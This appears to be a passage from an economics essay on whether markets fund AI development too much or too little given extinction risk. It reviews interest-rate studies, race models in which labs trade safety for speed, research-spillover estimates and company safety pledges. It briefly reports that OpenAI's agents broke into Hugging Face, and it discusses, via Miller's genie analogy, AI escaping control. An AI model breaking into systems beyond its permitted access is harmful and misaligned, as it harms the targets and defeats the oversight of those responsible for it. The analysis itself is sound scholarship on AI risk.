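In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. They later compared countries and found that medium-term real rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where growth turned out to be faster.

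Low interest rates are much better evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth than that they don't fear extinction. An annual extinction risk of 1% adds up to about a 26% chance over 30 years, but it would raise interest rates by only about one percentage point, which could easily have some other cause. People who fear extinction might also keep saving in case they are wrong. If most investors don't believe an explosion is coming, they don't need Miller's reasoning to disregard it. Interest rates can't show whether the few who do believe in it are buying AI shares.

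Andrews and Farboodi study how interest rates change when news about AI arrives. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields on ordinary US government bonds and on inflation-protected bonds over windows of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each release. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

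To judge whether chance could explain this, they compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, they found that the probability of such a large movement by chance was about 4% for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time instead, gave 8% and 15%, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

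They also sorted the releases by how the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, changed around each release date. The forecast date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17 that seemed to bring AGI closer.

Yields fell, but on the simple theory, news that AGI was closer should have raised them. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that if their basic model is right, the average AI release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual probability investors assigned to an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that annual probability would have fallen by almost three percentage points. It is hard to believe that investors started with that much fear (or hope) and lost it as AI improved, unless other news kept restoring it between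 releases.

Andrews and Farboodi describe their model's assumptions as restrictive and list several other explanations. AI profits may go to rich households that save much of their income and so buy more safe bonds. Good news about AI may also improve the government's expected finances, which makes its debt safer. A newer paper by Maresca offers a third explanation. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The rate falls because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Since expectations of AI raise interest rates in Maresca's first model and AI lowers them in the second, a change in yields alone is weak evidence of what investors believe.

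A follow-up study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), separates models that anyone can download from those that the developer keeps private. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around the private releases and rose around the open ones. Bond investors therefore seem to be reacting to something more specific than the arrival of AGI.

None of this evidence could distinguish Path 1 from Path 2. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, shows that in its model "doom" and "bliss" affect asset prices in the same way, because another dollar is worthless in both. Miller makes a similar claim about small investors. If he is right, bond prices would look the same whether people expected AI to save them or kill them. The bond studies also concern the beliefs of the market as a whole, so they don't show why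 anyone bought shares in an AI company.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, suggests that people may buy AI stocks because they fear losing their income to AI, rather than out of optimism. In Chen's model, a household can't buy the privately held capital that would gain the most, so it buys publicly traded AI stocks as partial insurance. In the main calculations, an AI singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Because AI stocks do well when this happens, the household will pay extra for them.

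In Chen's model, with a 0.5% annual chance of such a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI stocks trade at about 15.5 times their dividends and other stocks at about 11. With a 1% chance, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12. This resembles the third row of the table above, because the risk of extinction replaces outcomes in which AI stocks would have paid off. The hedge works only if shares keep their value through the singularity, so an investor who buys AI stocks as a hedge has to reject Miller's premise about money, at least for the futures they are insuring against.

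These figures need some caution because AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The valuations come from a different part of the model, but they depend on parameters the agents chose, and the paper doesn't test whether anyone buys AI stocks as insurance. It notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. This is consistent with a premium for AI stocks, but investors who expected only fast-growing profits could also have pushed up these prices.

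## The case that competition draws too much money into every path

Miller's small investor ignores the catastrophe partly because somebody else would fund the firm anyway. A firm can likewise reason that if it holds back, a rival will build the AGI. Some economists therefore see the race between firms as the main market failure, and think it can draw too much money even into projects whose founders mean well. Racing firms waste money trying to take a prize from one another, and they cut corners to get there first, which could do much more harm than the wasted money.

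### Business stealing

Business stealing happens when part of a firm's profit is money its rivals would otherwise have made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one laboratory is on course to build an AGI that will earn it $10 billion. A newcomer could spend $4 billion for an even chance of getting there first. It would earn $5 billion on average, for an expected profit of $1 billion, so it joins the race. But the first laboratory now expects to earn $5 billion less. If the race brings the AGI forward a little, and customers gain $500 million from having it sooner, people as a whole are $3.5 billion worse off.

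The derivation of Miller's claim left out this loss to rivals. If b is the part of the last dollar's return that comes from rivals, the wedge becomes

p′(x)·v·(N − m) − b

On a dystopian path, both parts of the externality are negative, so business stealing makes the overfunding worse. On a utopian path, the two parts have opposite signs, and investors put in too much if the business-stealing part, b, is larger.

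That seems unlikely if the stakes are even roughly as large as Miller supposes. Investors stop when the last dollar roughly breaks even, so b is normally no more than about a dollar. In the worked example, each dollar invested in the utopian path was worth almost $80 to everyone else. Business stealing could outweigh that benefit only if $1 billion raised the chance of utopia by less than about one in 80 million. To show that a good path gets too much money, one has to show that the race makes the path more dangerous, not just that it wastes some of the money.

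### The genie conjurers

Miller's chapter in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues uses a fairy tale to explain how this could happen. A magical book lets its reader summon a genie, but the reader must choose how powerful to make it. A genie with too little power is useless, and one with too much will escape control and destroy mankind. The "slave point" lies somewhere in between, and a genie near it will probably obey and hand over tons of gold. Nobody knows where that point is. If it is low, AGI is easy to build and easy to lose control of, perhaps because there are many simple self-improving algorithms that researchers happen not to have found. If it is high, AGI is hard to build, and a cautious design will probably achieve nothing.

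The conjurer chooses a power level and then learns that other people have the same book. They will all summon their genies at the same moment, with the same slave point. Miller argues that the conjurer should now choose a higher level.

Suppose the slave point is equally likely to be low or high. If it is low, there is a 90% chance that someone else's genie will destroy the world whatever this conjurer does, and if it is high, there is no such chance. The conjurer's choice then matters in only 55 of 100 cases, and the slave point is high in 50 of those. So the conjurer should choose as though the probability of a high slave point were 91%, not 50%, which favours a stronger genie. The other conjurers can work this out too. When they choose stronger genies, the 90% chance rises, which gives everyone a reason to choose even stronger ones.

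The argument requires disasters to be imperfectly correlated. Miller points out that if one firm's intelligence explosion meant that every firm had one, the rivals' explosions wouldn't affect anyone's choice. They also wouldn't affect it if the explosions were completely independent, because the world's survival would then be no evidence about the slave point.

The argument so far assumes that gold keeps its value however many genies produce it. Miller then supposes that more gold makes each ton worth less, which affects the conjurer's choice in two opposing ways. If the slave point is low, either somebody destroys the world or many people get rich together, and their gold is worth less. A low slave point is therefore even less worth planning for, which favours a stronger genie. But the expected prize is also smaller, so it is less worth risking the world for. Miller concludes that the total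 effect could go either way. The effect is clear only for military rivals, such as the United States and China, which would both choose more power if each would suffer badly when the other alone had a controllable AGI.

The ambiguity matters for commercial firms because competition normally shrinks the prize. If several laboratories would end up selling similar AGIs at low prices, their backers have less reason to accept the danger.

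### Racing to the precipice

In Miller's story, rivals change what a firm believes about the technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that a race can also be dangerous because taking precautions slows a team down. In its model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

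A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s·e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs ε more risk. The gain and the loss balance when

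s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Every extra team makes all the others less careful, because a team that will probably lose has less to gain from making its own AI safe.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. Extra teams make this worse too, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader.

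In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the larger risks. When μ is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

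Risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, a result Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. With an e of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In this case only weak teams take risks, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

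The model implies that an investor who funds one more team can make AI more dangerous, even if that team is as careful as the rest. The team's effect on its rivals' safety is an externality, which its own chance of causing a disaster doesn't include. But the model doesn't support less funding for everyone. When capabilities are public, money that widened the leader's lead would let the leader be more careful. The model also doesn't let teams choose how much to spend or whether to build an AI at all.

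### A loss that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (last revised May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan argues that even the prospect of a severe disaster won't make firms slow down if the disaster would hit the firm that waits as hard as the firm that acts.

Two players are competing to deploy an AGI worth V, and whoever deploys first pays a cost, I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise there is a shared catastrophe, and each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

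- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player comparing the two finds the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, on both sides. It cancels, and moving first is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

The size of the catastrophe has dropped out. It would matter to a player who only asked whether deployment was worthwhile in itself, since that requires

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

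Between these two thresholds, players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this the "suicide region". If the winner takes everything, so that S is zero, the region exists for any D above zero, and it widens as D grows. (For a larger S, D has to exceed S·I/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. The paper prints a different condition, apparently because of a slip in the algebra.)

In an invented example, an AGI is worth $50 billion, costs $10 billion to deploy, and has a 90% chance of being safe. The winner gets all of its value, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. A player who deploys expects to gain $45 billion from the AGI but lose $10 billion to deployment and $100 billion to the risk of catastrophe, for a net loss of $65 billion. A player who waits expects to lose $100 billion, because the rival deploys the same AGI. Deploying is the better choice here, and would be for any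 AGI worth more than about $11 billion, even if a catastrophe cost each player $100 trillion.

A planner who cares about both players adds their payoffs together. The loss now counts twice, and deployment is worthwhile only if

V > [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

In the example, the planner would wait to deploy the AGI until it was worth $233 billion. A player with no rival to fear would deploy at $122 billion, which is still too early, because it would count only its own loss from a catastrophe. Even the planner's figure is far too low if the catastrophe would also hurt people outside the race, whom this planner ignores.

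The race reduces m in the earlier derivation to zero, so players stop counting even their own share of the harm. This hardly matters for a selfish shareholder, whose share in the worked example was only $10, but it matters much more for a government, or for a founder who cares about humanity and would otherwise count the losses of millions of people.

Such founders may even race harder. If a player thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, reaching AGI first has an extra value of D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If the player in the example puts its rival's chance of a safe deployment at 80%, the premium is $100 billion, and the player would deploy even an AGI that was otherwise worth nothing. This seems the most plausible way for a race to lead investors to overfund well-meant projects, because two laboratories can each raise money by promising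 to be the more careful one when at most one of them can be.

One of Tan's two remedies is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, so that it doesn't cancel out. When the winner takes everything, a liability of 2D raises the threshold to the planner's level. In the example, 2D is $2 trillion, and nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. Tan therefore wants a firm to post the money beforehand and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. He concedes that no firm or state could post 2D against global ruin, but a smaller sum would still narrow the suicide region. The required sum may also be lower than he calculates. He multiplies it by the chance of disaster, but under his rule an uncertified firm forfeits the money whether or not anything goes wrong, so 2(1 − π)D, or $200 billion, would be enough.

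The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. The follower's share has to be at least

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

which is about 48% in the example and approaches half as D grows. If the players split the prize equally, neither wants to go first, since the leader alone pays I. The remedies also work together. With a quarter of the prize going to the follower, the liability needed in Tan's equation falls from $2 trillion to $950 billion.

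### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model in which a shared risk can stop a race. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If they make the same choice, each is equally likely to be first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk.

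When its rival is holding back, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning, and loses c. Restraint is therefore stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the right-hand side is 24. If c is 30, neither country wants to break away from joint restraint. If c is 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did.

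But when the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c anyway, so joining in is worth 24 no matter how large c is. Tan found the same cancellation, and it means the countries can get stuck in a race even when the risk is large enough to make restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, since a country will accelerate if it believes its rival is doing so.

The two papers differ over what happens if a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, nobody bears the extra risk if both players hold back. Tan explains the difference by saying that he describes a race already under way, while they describe the choice of whether to start one.

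The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Suppose that in Tan's example the rival would deploy with probability q, and that otherwise nobody would. Waiting then has an expected loss of q times $100 billion, while deploying has an expected loss of $65 billion, so deploying is better only if q is above 65%. If the catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion, q would have to be above 96.5%. So a worse catastrophe does deter a player who thinks the rival might wait. The same would be true if waiting gave researchers time to make the AGI safer.

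The real disagreement is over whether rivals can have that hope. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would prefer to cooperate if each could count on the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create the conditions for cooperation.

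*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such games. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They did not always race or always hold back, which fits the trust dilemma better than Tan's certainty. But no participant had a real catastrophe or a real fortune at stake.

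### Speed, safety and the number of firms

None of these models shows much about how the amount of money matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer by modeling firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom once it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, which resembles Tan's suicide region.

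Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. But according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the effect on how dangerous the AGI is when it arrives reverses at that critical size. More investment is therefore not always worse for safety, and merging firms could sometimes do more good than cutting their funding.

Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments. This delay can lead to less entry than would be best for the firms jointly. That possibility counts against the claim that every path gets too much money, at least where a firm can learn a lot by watching its rivals and loses little by coming second.

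Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize and how much from laboratories ignoring the risk they impose on one another. In the model, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule in their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

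Gan then removes the two causes one at a time. The contest's share of the difference in risk depends on which cause is removed first, but it averages 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%, and the ignored risk to other laboratories becomes the larger cause.

These percentages illustrate the argument more than they support it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose to race at the assumed speed. Impatience and the ignored risk can explain only a small part of that speed, so the contest has to explain the rest. The common rule is also designed to benefit only the laboratories. If it included harm to the rest of humanity, the external harm that concerns Miller would probably look much larger relative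 to the contest.

### Do AI companies behave as if they were racing?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the behaviour of the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which can be only as careful as its lead allows.

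Calls came in July and September 2026 for the companies to pace development together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company promised to slow down alone. A firm in a race would plausibly behave like this, acting alone on measures that barely slow it down and asking for the rest to be joint. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

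Later in September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. Even requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

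But there are other explanations for what the companies did. Anthropic may have decided that its old pledge was unworkable, or that investors would dislike it, whatever its rivals were doing. A leading company can protect its position by persuading everyone to slow down, and a joint slowdown can raise profits much as a cartel does. The calls may also reflect fear of the technology itself, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, and a monopolist could have the same fear.

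The insistence on slowing down together is somewhat better evidence of a race than the wish to slow down, because a company worried only about its own models could stop by itself. But companies have sometimes paused work alone, and they would have little reason to do so if rivals were certain to take their place.

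## The case that AI is underfunded because its developers keep little of its value

A rival that takes a laboratory's customers may also learn from its research and charge less for the product. The laboratory's investors don't receive those gains. Many economists who study innovation think such gains have usually been much larger than the losses to rivals. If AI resembles earlier technologies, investors put too little money into it, even allowing for the waste of a race.

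### How value escapes

One reason AI developers keep little of the value they create is that customers can pay less than a product is worth to them. Suppose a company charges $50 for an AI system to read a medical scan. The scan is worth $50 to one patient and $500 to another, but the company can't tell them apart, so it charges both the same. The second patient keeps $450 of the value. If competitors later push the price down to $5, patients keep nearly all the value.

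The other way is through knowledge, as in the wheat example. Rivals read a laboratory's papers, hire its staff and reverse-engineer its products. Sometimes they learn a lot just from seeing that an approach works.

If s is what customers and other researchers gain from the last dollar without paying for it, and b is still the loss to rivals, the wedge becomes

p′(x)·v·(N − m) − b + s

For research with no chance of causing an intelligence explosion, the first term is zero, so investors put in too little whenever s is larger than b.

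### The share that innovators keep

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the surplus from their innovations, the value to society above the cost of producing them. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) restates this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. Nordhaus inferred the share from how productivity growth affected prices and profits, since producers keep as profit any cost savings they don't pass on to customers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators initially kept about 7%, and that their share shrank by about a fifth each year.

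Such a small share doesn't prove that anyone invests too little. If an invention costs $100 million and is worth $1.1 billion, an inventor who keeps 2.2% of the $1 billion surplus still makes a profit of $22 million, so the invention goes ahead. Society loses out on projects that would, for example, cost $100 million, return only $95 million to the inventor and give other people $900 million. To find out how common such projects are, economists need to know what additional research would be worth.

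### A year without research

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start with the average return on all research. They imagine that everyone stops innovating for a year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. People save a year's research budget, which is about 2.7% of GDP in the United States. But every later advance arrives a year late, so in each future year people are 1.8% poorer than they would have been. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 36% of one year's income. The return on a dollar of research is therefore

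(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = $13.30

This method counts the failed projects along with the successful ones. It also deals with business stealing, because a sale that one firm takes from another adds nothing to GDP. Its main weakness is the assumption that research spending produces all the growth in productivity. Jones and Summers therefore try several corrections, one at a time:

| Assumption | Return on $1 of research |
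|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits take 10 years to arrive | $8.10 |
| Benefits take 20 years to arrive | $4.90 |
| New ideas also require the private sector's net investment in equipment and buildings | $5.30 |
| New ideas also require all the growth in capital per person | $4.00 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |

The two rows that add investment show the return on each dollar of research and investment combined. Jones and Summers consider $5 a conservative overall estimate, and think reasonable allowances for better health or overstated inflation could raise it to $10 or even $20. These figures leave out most of the benefit to other countries. But if half of productivity growth came from ideas that cost nothing to find or apply, the return would be half as large.

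The next dollar invested may also do less good than the average one. Jones and Summers reply that investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups barely predicted the start-ups' eventual returns. If nobody can tell which projects will succeed, those that narrowly miss funding may be nearly as good as those that get it. This reply is less convincing for AI if more money mostly bids up the price of scarce chips and researchers, because the money then buys little extra research.

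### Separating learning from stealing

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimate the return on additional research directly. They also separately estimate how much other firms gain by learning from a firm's research and how much its rivals lose. This is hard because a firm's rivals are often the firms best able to learn from it.

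They measure how close firms are in two ways. Firms that patent in the same fields are close in technology, and firms that sell in the same industries are close in the market. Because two firms can be close in one way and far apart in the other, the economists can compare what happens to a firm when others close to it in technology do more research with what happens when its competitors do. A promising discovery could lead a whole field to spend more at once, so they also use changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to discoveries. Bloom and colleagues find that learning clearly outweighs stealing, and that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it.

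Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeat the exercise with data up to 2015 and a sample of 1,985 American firms. They put the return on additional research at 13.6% for the firm and 57.7% for society. The ratio of the social return to the firm's return had risen from about three in the mid-1980s to about four.

Firms tended to have higher market value and productivity when other firms working on similar technologies did more research. When their competitors did more research, they tended to have lower market value and fewer patents, with no clear effect on productivity. When Lucking and colleagues used only the changes in research explained by tax credits, the effect of research on similar technologies fell by two-thirds for market value but held up better for productivity. Part of the original effect on market value may therefore have come from good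 news that reached a whole field at once.

This is the best evidence for the underfunding view, because it concerns additional research and subtracts the losses to rivals. Bloom and colleagues find that small firms' research is worth less to society because those firms tend to work in technological niches. The leading AI laboratories work on methods that much of the economy could use, so the evidence may understate the case for AI.

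But those laboratories might keep more of the value than past innovators did. The innovators Nordhaus studied lost most of their profits as others caught up. A laboratory whose AI did its research might improve faster than anyone could copy it, and so keep a large share for a long time. The more sudden the intelligence explosion, the worse the historical 2.2% would be as an estimate of that share.

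Learning doesn't always benefit outsiders either. If a laboratory discovers a cheap way to build an AI that nobody can control, each rival that learns the method adds to the danger. An economist who included that knowledge in s at its commercial value would be counting a harm as a benefit.

### The cost of delay

Jones and Summers measure a year's delay in lost income, while some supporters of faster AI development count the deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually cure whatever kills half of them, each year of delay means 30 million more deaths, or about 80,000 a day. On this view, people also die because of caution, and others overlook these deaths because they result from familiar diseases instead of an accident that makes the news.

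Those deaths are mostly external to the investment decision. A laboratory that developed a cure a year earlier would start earning money from it a year sooner, but the patients it saved would gain far more than they paid.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), though his main concern was the enormous number of future people who would never live. He concluded that anyone who counts those people should care much more about safety than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. The case for haste is stronger for someone who cares only about people already alive, because some of them will die during the wait.

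Even that person has a reason to wait if waiting makes AI safer. Suppose AI would end death. A year's delay would then mean 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of eight billion people. If every life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile if it takes more than 0.75 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who favour speed have to believe that a year of safety research would reduce the risk by less than that, or that nobody would use the year well.

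The argument applies to some kinds of AI spending more than others. Spending that only changes which laboratory makes a discovery saves no lives. But if governments or companies hold back a dangerous system until they can control it, funding safety research shortens the wait. The harm from delay is then a reason to fund the utopian path in particular, which is half of what Miller claimed.

### Averages from a world that survived

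All these estimates come from research that didn't cause human extinction, because otherwise no one would be alive to make them. GDP also doesn't reflect a serious risk of extinction created by research if the disaster doesn't happen.

The gap matters because even a modest risk could cancel the measured gains. In Jones and Summers's calculation, a year's research makes people 1.8% richer permanently. If that research also brought a 1.8% chance of ending all future income, the expected gain would be roughly zero, even without counting the value of the lives lost. People who ran that risk every year would still have about a one in four chance of getting through 75 years unharmed, so a long run of good years can't rule out a risk large enough to cancel the gain.

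Nobody thinks that breeding wheat or designing microprocessors carried a risk like that, so the average benefit of research is a poor guide to a project that does. In the worked example, each dollar for the dystopian project did almost $80 of harm to other people. On Jones and Summers's conservative estimate, ordinary research gives $5 of benefit for each dollar spent, or $4 after subtracting the dollar that a marginal investor gets back. A benefit of that size would outweigh the danger only if $1 billion of funding raised the chance of disaster by less than one in 20 million.

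Past research hasn't produced a utopia either, so its average returns could understate the value of AI as easily as overstate it. They are a reasonable guide to the value of AI that reads scans or writes software in a world that otherwise changes little. But they aren't enough to decide how to weigh that ordinary growth against a risk of extinction.

### When optimism pays for the buildout

Investors might still fund enough AI if they overestimated how much money they would make from it. According to Cafe Hayek, Nordhaus suggested that excess optimism is one reason innovators work for so little.

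*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models how such optimism could leave lasting benefits. In the model, workers spend their wages and own nothing. Capitalists own all the capital and want to save more as they get richer. AI is a kind of capital that does workers' tasks, so building more of it moves income to capitalists. Their extra saving lowers interest rates in the long run, which makes a large amount of capital cheaper to maintain.

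As a result, the economy can settle at a low level of capital with little AI or a high level with a lot of AI. A threshold level of capital separates the two. If investors in the low-capital economy have accurate expectations, they won't build enough to cross it, even though the high-capital economy would sustain itself once it existed.

Now suppose investors overestimate the annual return on capital by x percentage points. They bid up the price of capital, and the higher price encourages more building. As the returns disappoint them, their error shrinks:

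x(t) = x₀ / (1 + h·t)

Here x₀ is the initial error, t is the time in years, and h is how quickly investors start to learn. With an invented x₀ of 10 points and an h of 0.25, the error falls to 5 points after four years and 2.5 after twelve.

The outcome depends on whether the economy crosses the threshold before investors' optimism runs out. Once AI is in use, each addition to the capital stock reduces the optimism needed to keep the economy moving toward the threshold. If the economy crosses in time, prices fall back to a justified level, but the capital remains and the economy continues to the high level. If investors learn too soon that prices are too high, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it started.

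In the model, workers' wages never fall below their starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, wages end up higher, although workers receive a smaller share of total income. The capitalists fund the boom by consuming less while it lasts, and they bear the fall in prices afterwards, but a successful boom also leaves them with more wealth and higher consumption.

Caballero quotes Keynes's view that the building of 1925 to 1929 greatly enriched the world, even though some of the investment was ill-judged. In the June version of his paper, he makes a similar point about the internet, which proved economically important even though share prices fell from their dot-com peak.

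The model shows that a bubble can benefit people who never bought into it, but not that the AI boom is doing so. Caballero uses illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to the actual economy. The protection for wages depends on firms adding enough ordinary capital alongside AI, and workers could lose if AI replaced them without that investment. The model also leaves out any chance of catastrophe, and a boom large enough to cross the threshold might be large enough to do irreversible harm.

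### What the level of spending can't show

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of that is for AI, but the size of the total makes it hard to conclude that AI is short of money.

But the same advances that make AI more profitable can make it more valuable to other people, so the amount of spending that is best for society may rise along with actual spending. An industry that spends $725 billion is underfunded if the best amount is $1 trillion and overfunded if it is $300 billion.

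Investors would have to be very optimistic to close a gap as large as the one Lucking and colleagues found. Suppose the last dollar invested is worth four times as much to society as a whole as to the investor. Investors with accurate expectations stop when that dollar returns $1 to them and $4 to society. If they overestimate their returns by a factor of two, they stop when it actually returns 50 cents to them and $2 to society, which is still too early. They would have to overestimate by a factor of four to reach the social optimum.

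We can't tell from total spending how wrong investors are. They might accurately expect huge profits, or be taking part in a race that none of them can risk losing. Miller's small investors would also add to the total, because they ignore the catastrophe. Even a large crash in AI shares wouldn't prove that AI had been overfunded, because investors can lose money on something that is worth far more to other people than it cost.

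Most capital spending also goes on data centres and their equipment, whereas the estimates by Bloom and colleagues are for research. A data centre can serve customers, train a more dangerous model or run experiments on how to control one. The industry could therefore be spending too much in total but too little on the research most likely to make an intelligence explosion go well.

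## The case that owners and prices restrain dangerous investment

The people who decide how a laboratory spends its money would themselves die in a human extinction. On the view most favourable to markets, this gives owners a reason to refuse the worst projects, while the prices of shares, labour and credit discourage many of the others. Miller's argument largely leaves out such restraint, because the investors he describes are too small to affect the firm.

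### Hanson's reply to Miller

In the reply printed with Miller's chapter, Robin Hanson objected that Miller imagines a single company developing an entire AI system in one go and remaking the world before anyone can react. Miller also assumes that the company is public, so anyone can buy its shares. Hanson thought a private firm was more likely to attempt something so ambitious and risky. In the United States in 2007, private firms accounted for 54.5% of business investment in buildings and equipment, and they seemed to respond 3.5 times as strongly as public firms to new opportunities. Controlling shareholders managed 83.2% of these private firms. Hanson argued that an owner in that position would probably consider the outcomes in which money is worthless.

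Those figures cover private firms of every kind, most of which need far less capital than an AI laboratory. By the end of 2026, several of the leading American developers had public shareholders. But a public company can have a controlling owner too. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of those at Alphabet. Miller's small investors may supply much of the money at these companies, but they don't have enough votes to control them.

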